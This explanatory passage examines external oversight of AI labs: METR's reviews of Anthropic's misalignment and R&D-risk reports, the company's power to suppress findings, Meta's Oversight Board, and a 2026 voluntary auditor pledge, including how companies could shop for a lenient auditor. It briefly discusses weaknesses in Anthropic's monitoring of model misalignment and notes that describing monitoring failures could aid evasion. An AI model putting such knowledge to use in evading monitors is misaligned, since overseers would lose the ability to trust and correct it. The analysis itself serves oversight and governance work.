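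| | October review (misalignment) | November review (automated R&D) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic shared | Its internal version of the report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| What Anthropic could suppress | Any part of the review, or all of it | Information that was not already public |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

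Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave little credit to its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

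Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold these examples, since a description of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. A reviewer with confidential access can take such evidence into account without publishing it. But a company's right to block a review makes published reviews harder to interpret. Suppose half of 100 reviews are critical and companies block 20 of those. Readers then see 50 favourable reviews and 30 critical, so the companies look safer than they are.

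In this case Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The terms for November were better still, because METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Readers would then at least know to be suspicious if important evidence was missing.

The November review also shows why it matters who judges whether a trigger has been met. It covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, but METR published it almost four months later. Even if the models had crossed a threshold in July, the review came too late to prompt any precautions that summer. Such a review would have more effect if a body with the power to halt a release received it before the release.

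Meta's Oversight Board, from which Suzanne Nossel draws lessons in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), has more power than METR but over smaller decisions. It can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has promised to comply, but its advice on Meta's general policies is not binding. Meta funds the board through a trust it cannot simply revoke, so it cannot cut off funding after an unwelcome ruling.

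The Oversight Board's independence from Facebook did not guarantee that it was well informed. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. The board could order Facebook to restore a post, but it had to rely on the company to explain how that system worked.

### Auditors that the companies choose

In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each pledged to hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies reached this agreement with a White House task force, after a September accord that had set no dates. The pledge is voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

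The bodies differ in how close they are to the companies they oversee.

| Body | Who selects it | Financial position | Main source of information | Can it halt a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The nonprofit's board | The business must provide staff and resources free | OpenAI's management and board papers | Yes |
| Anthropic's trust | The founders helped to choose the first trustees | Trustees should have no stake in the company | Anthropic | Not clearly |
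| METR, as a reviewer | Anthropic agreed to its access | It raises its own funds | Anthropic | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to choose the rest | Meta funds it through a trust | Meta and the users involved | No, it rules on posts |
| Auditors under the pledge | Each company | Each company hires its own | Probably the company | Not under the pledge |

METR has less reason to be lenient than an auditor that relies on its clients' fees and expects to be hired again. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing access to one company would not necessarily threaten its survival.

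A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a favourable one. Suppose each of five auditing firms would mistakenly approve an unsafe company 20% of the time. If someone else picks the auditor at random, the unsafe company has a 20% chance of approval. If the company can find out how each firm would judge it before choosing, and the firms judge independently, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that would approve it. A government body could assign auditors instead, or companies could pay into a common fund that an independent organisation spends on audits.

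The companies must hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, but they have until January 31 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls. An auditor that starts work in early January may therefore have no agreed standard to apply, and the company it is auditing will help write one.

The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by January 31 to review compliance. Such a committee could act on an auditor's findings if it received them in time and had the power to delay a model. The pledge sets no deadline for those findings, so the committees may meet before the auditors have anything to report.
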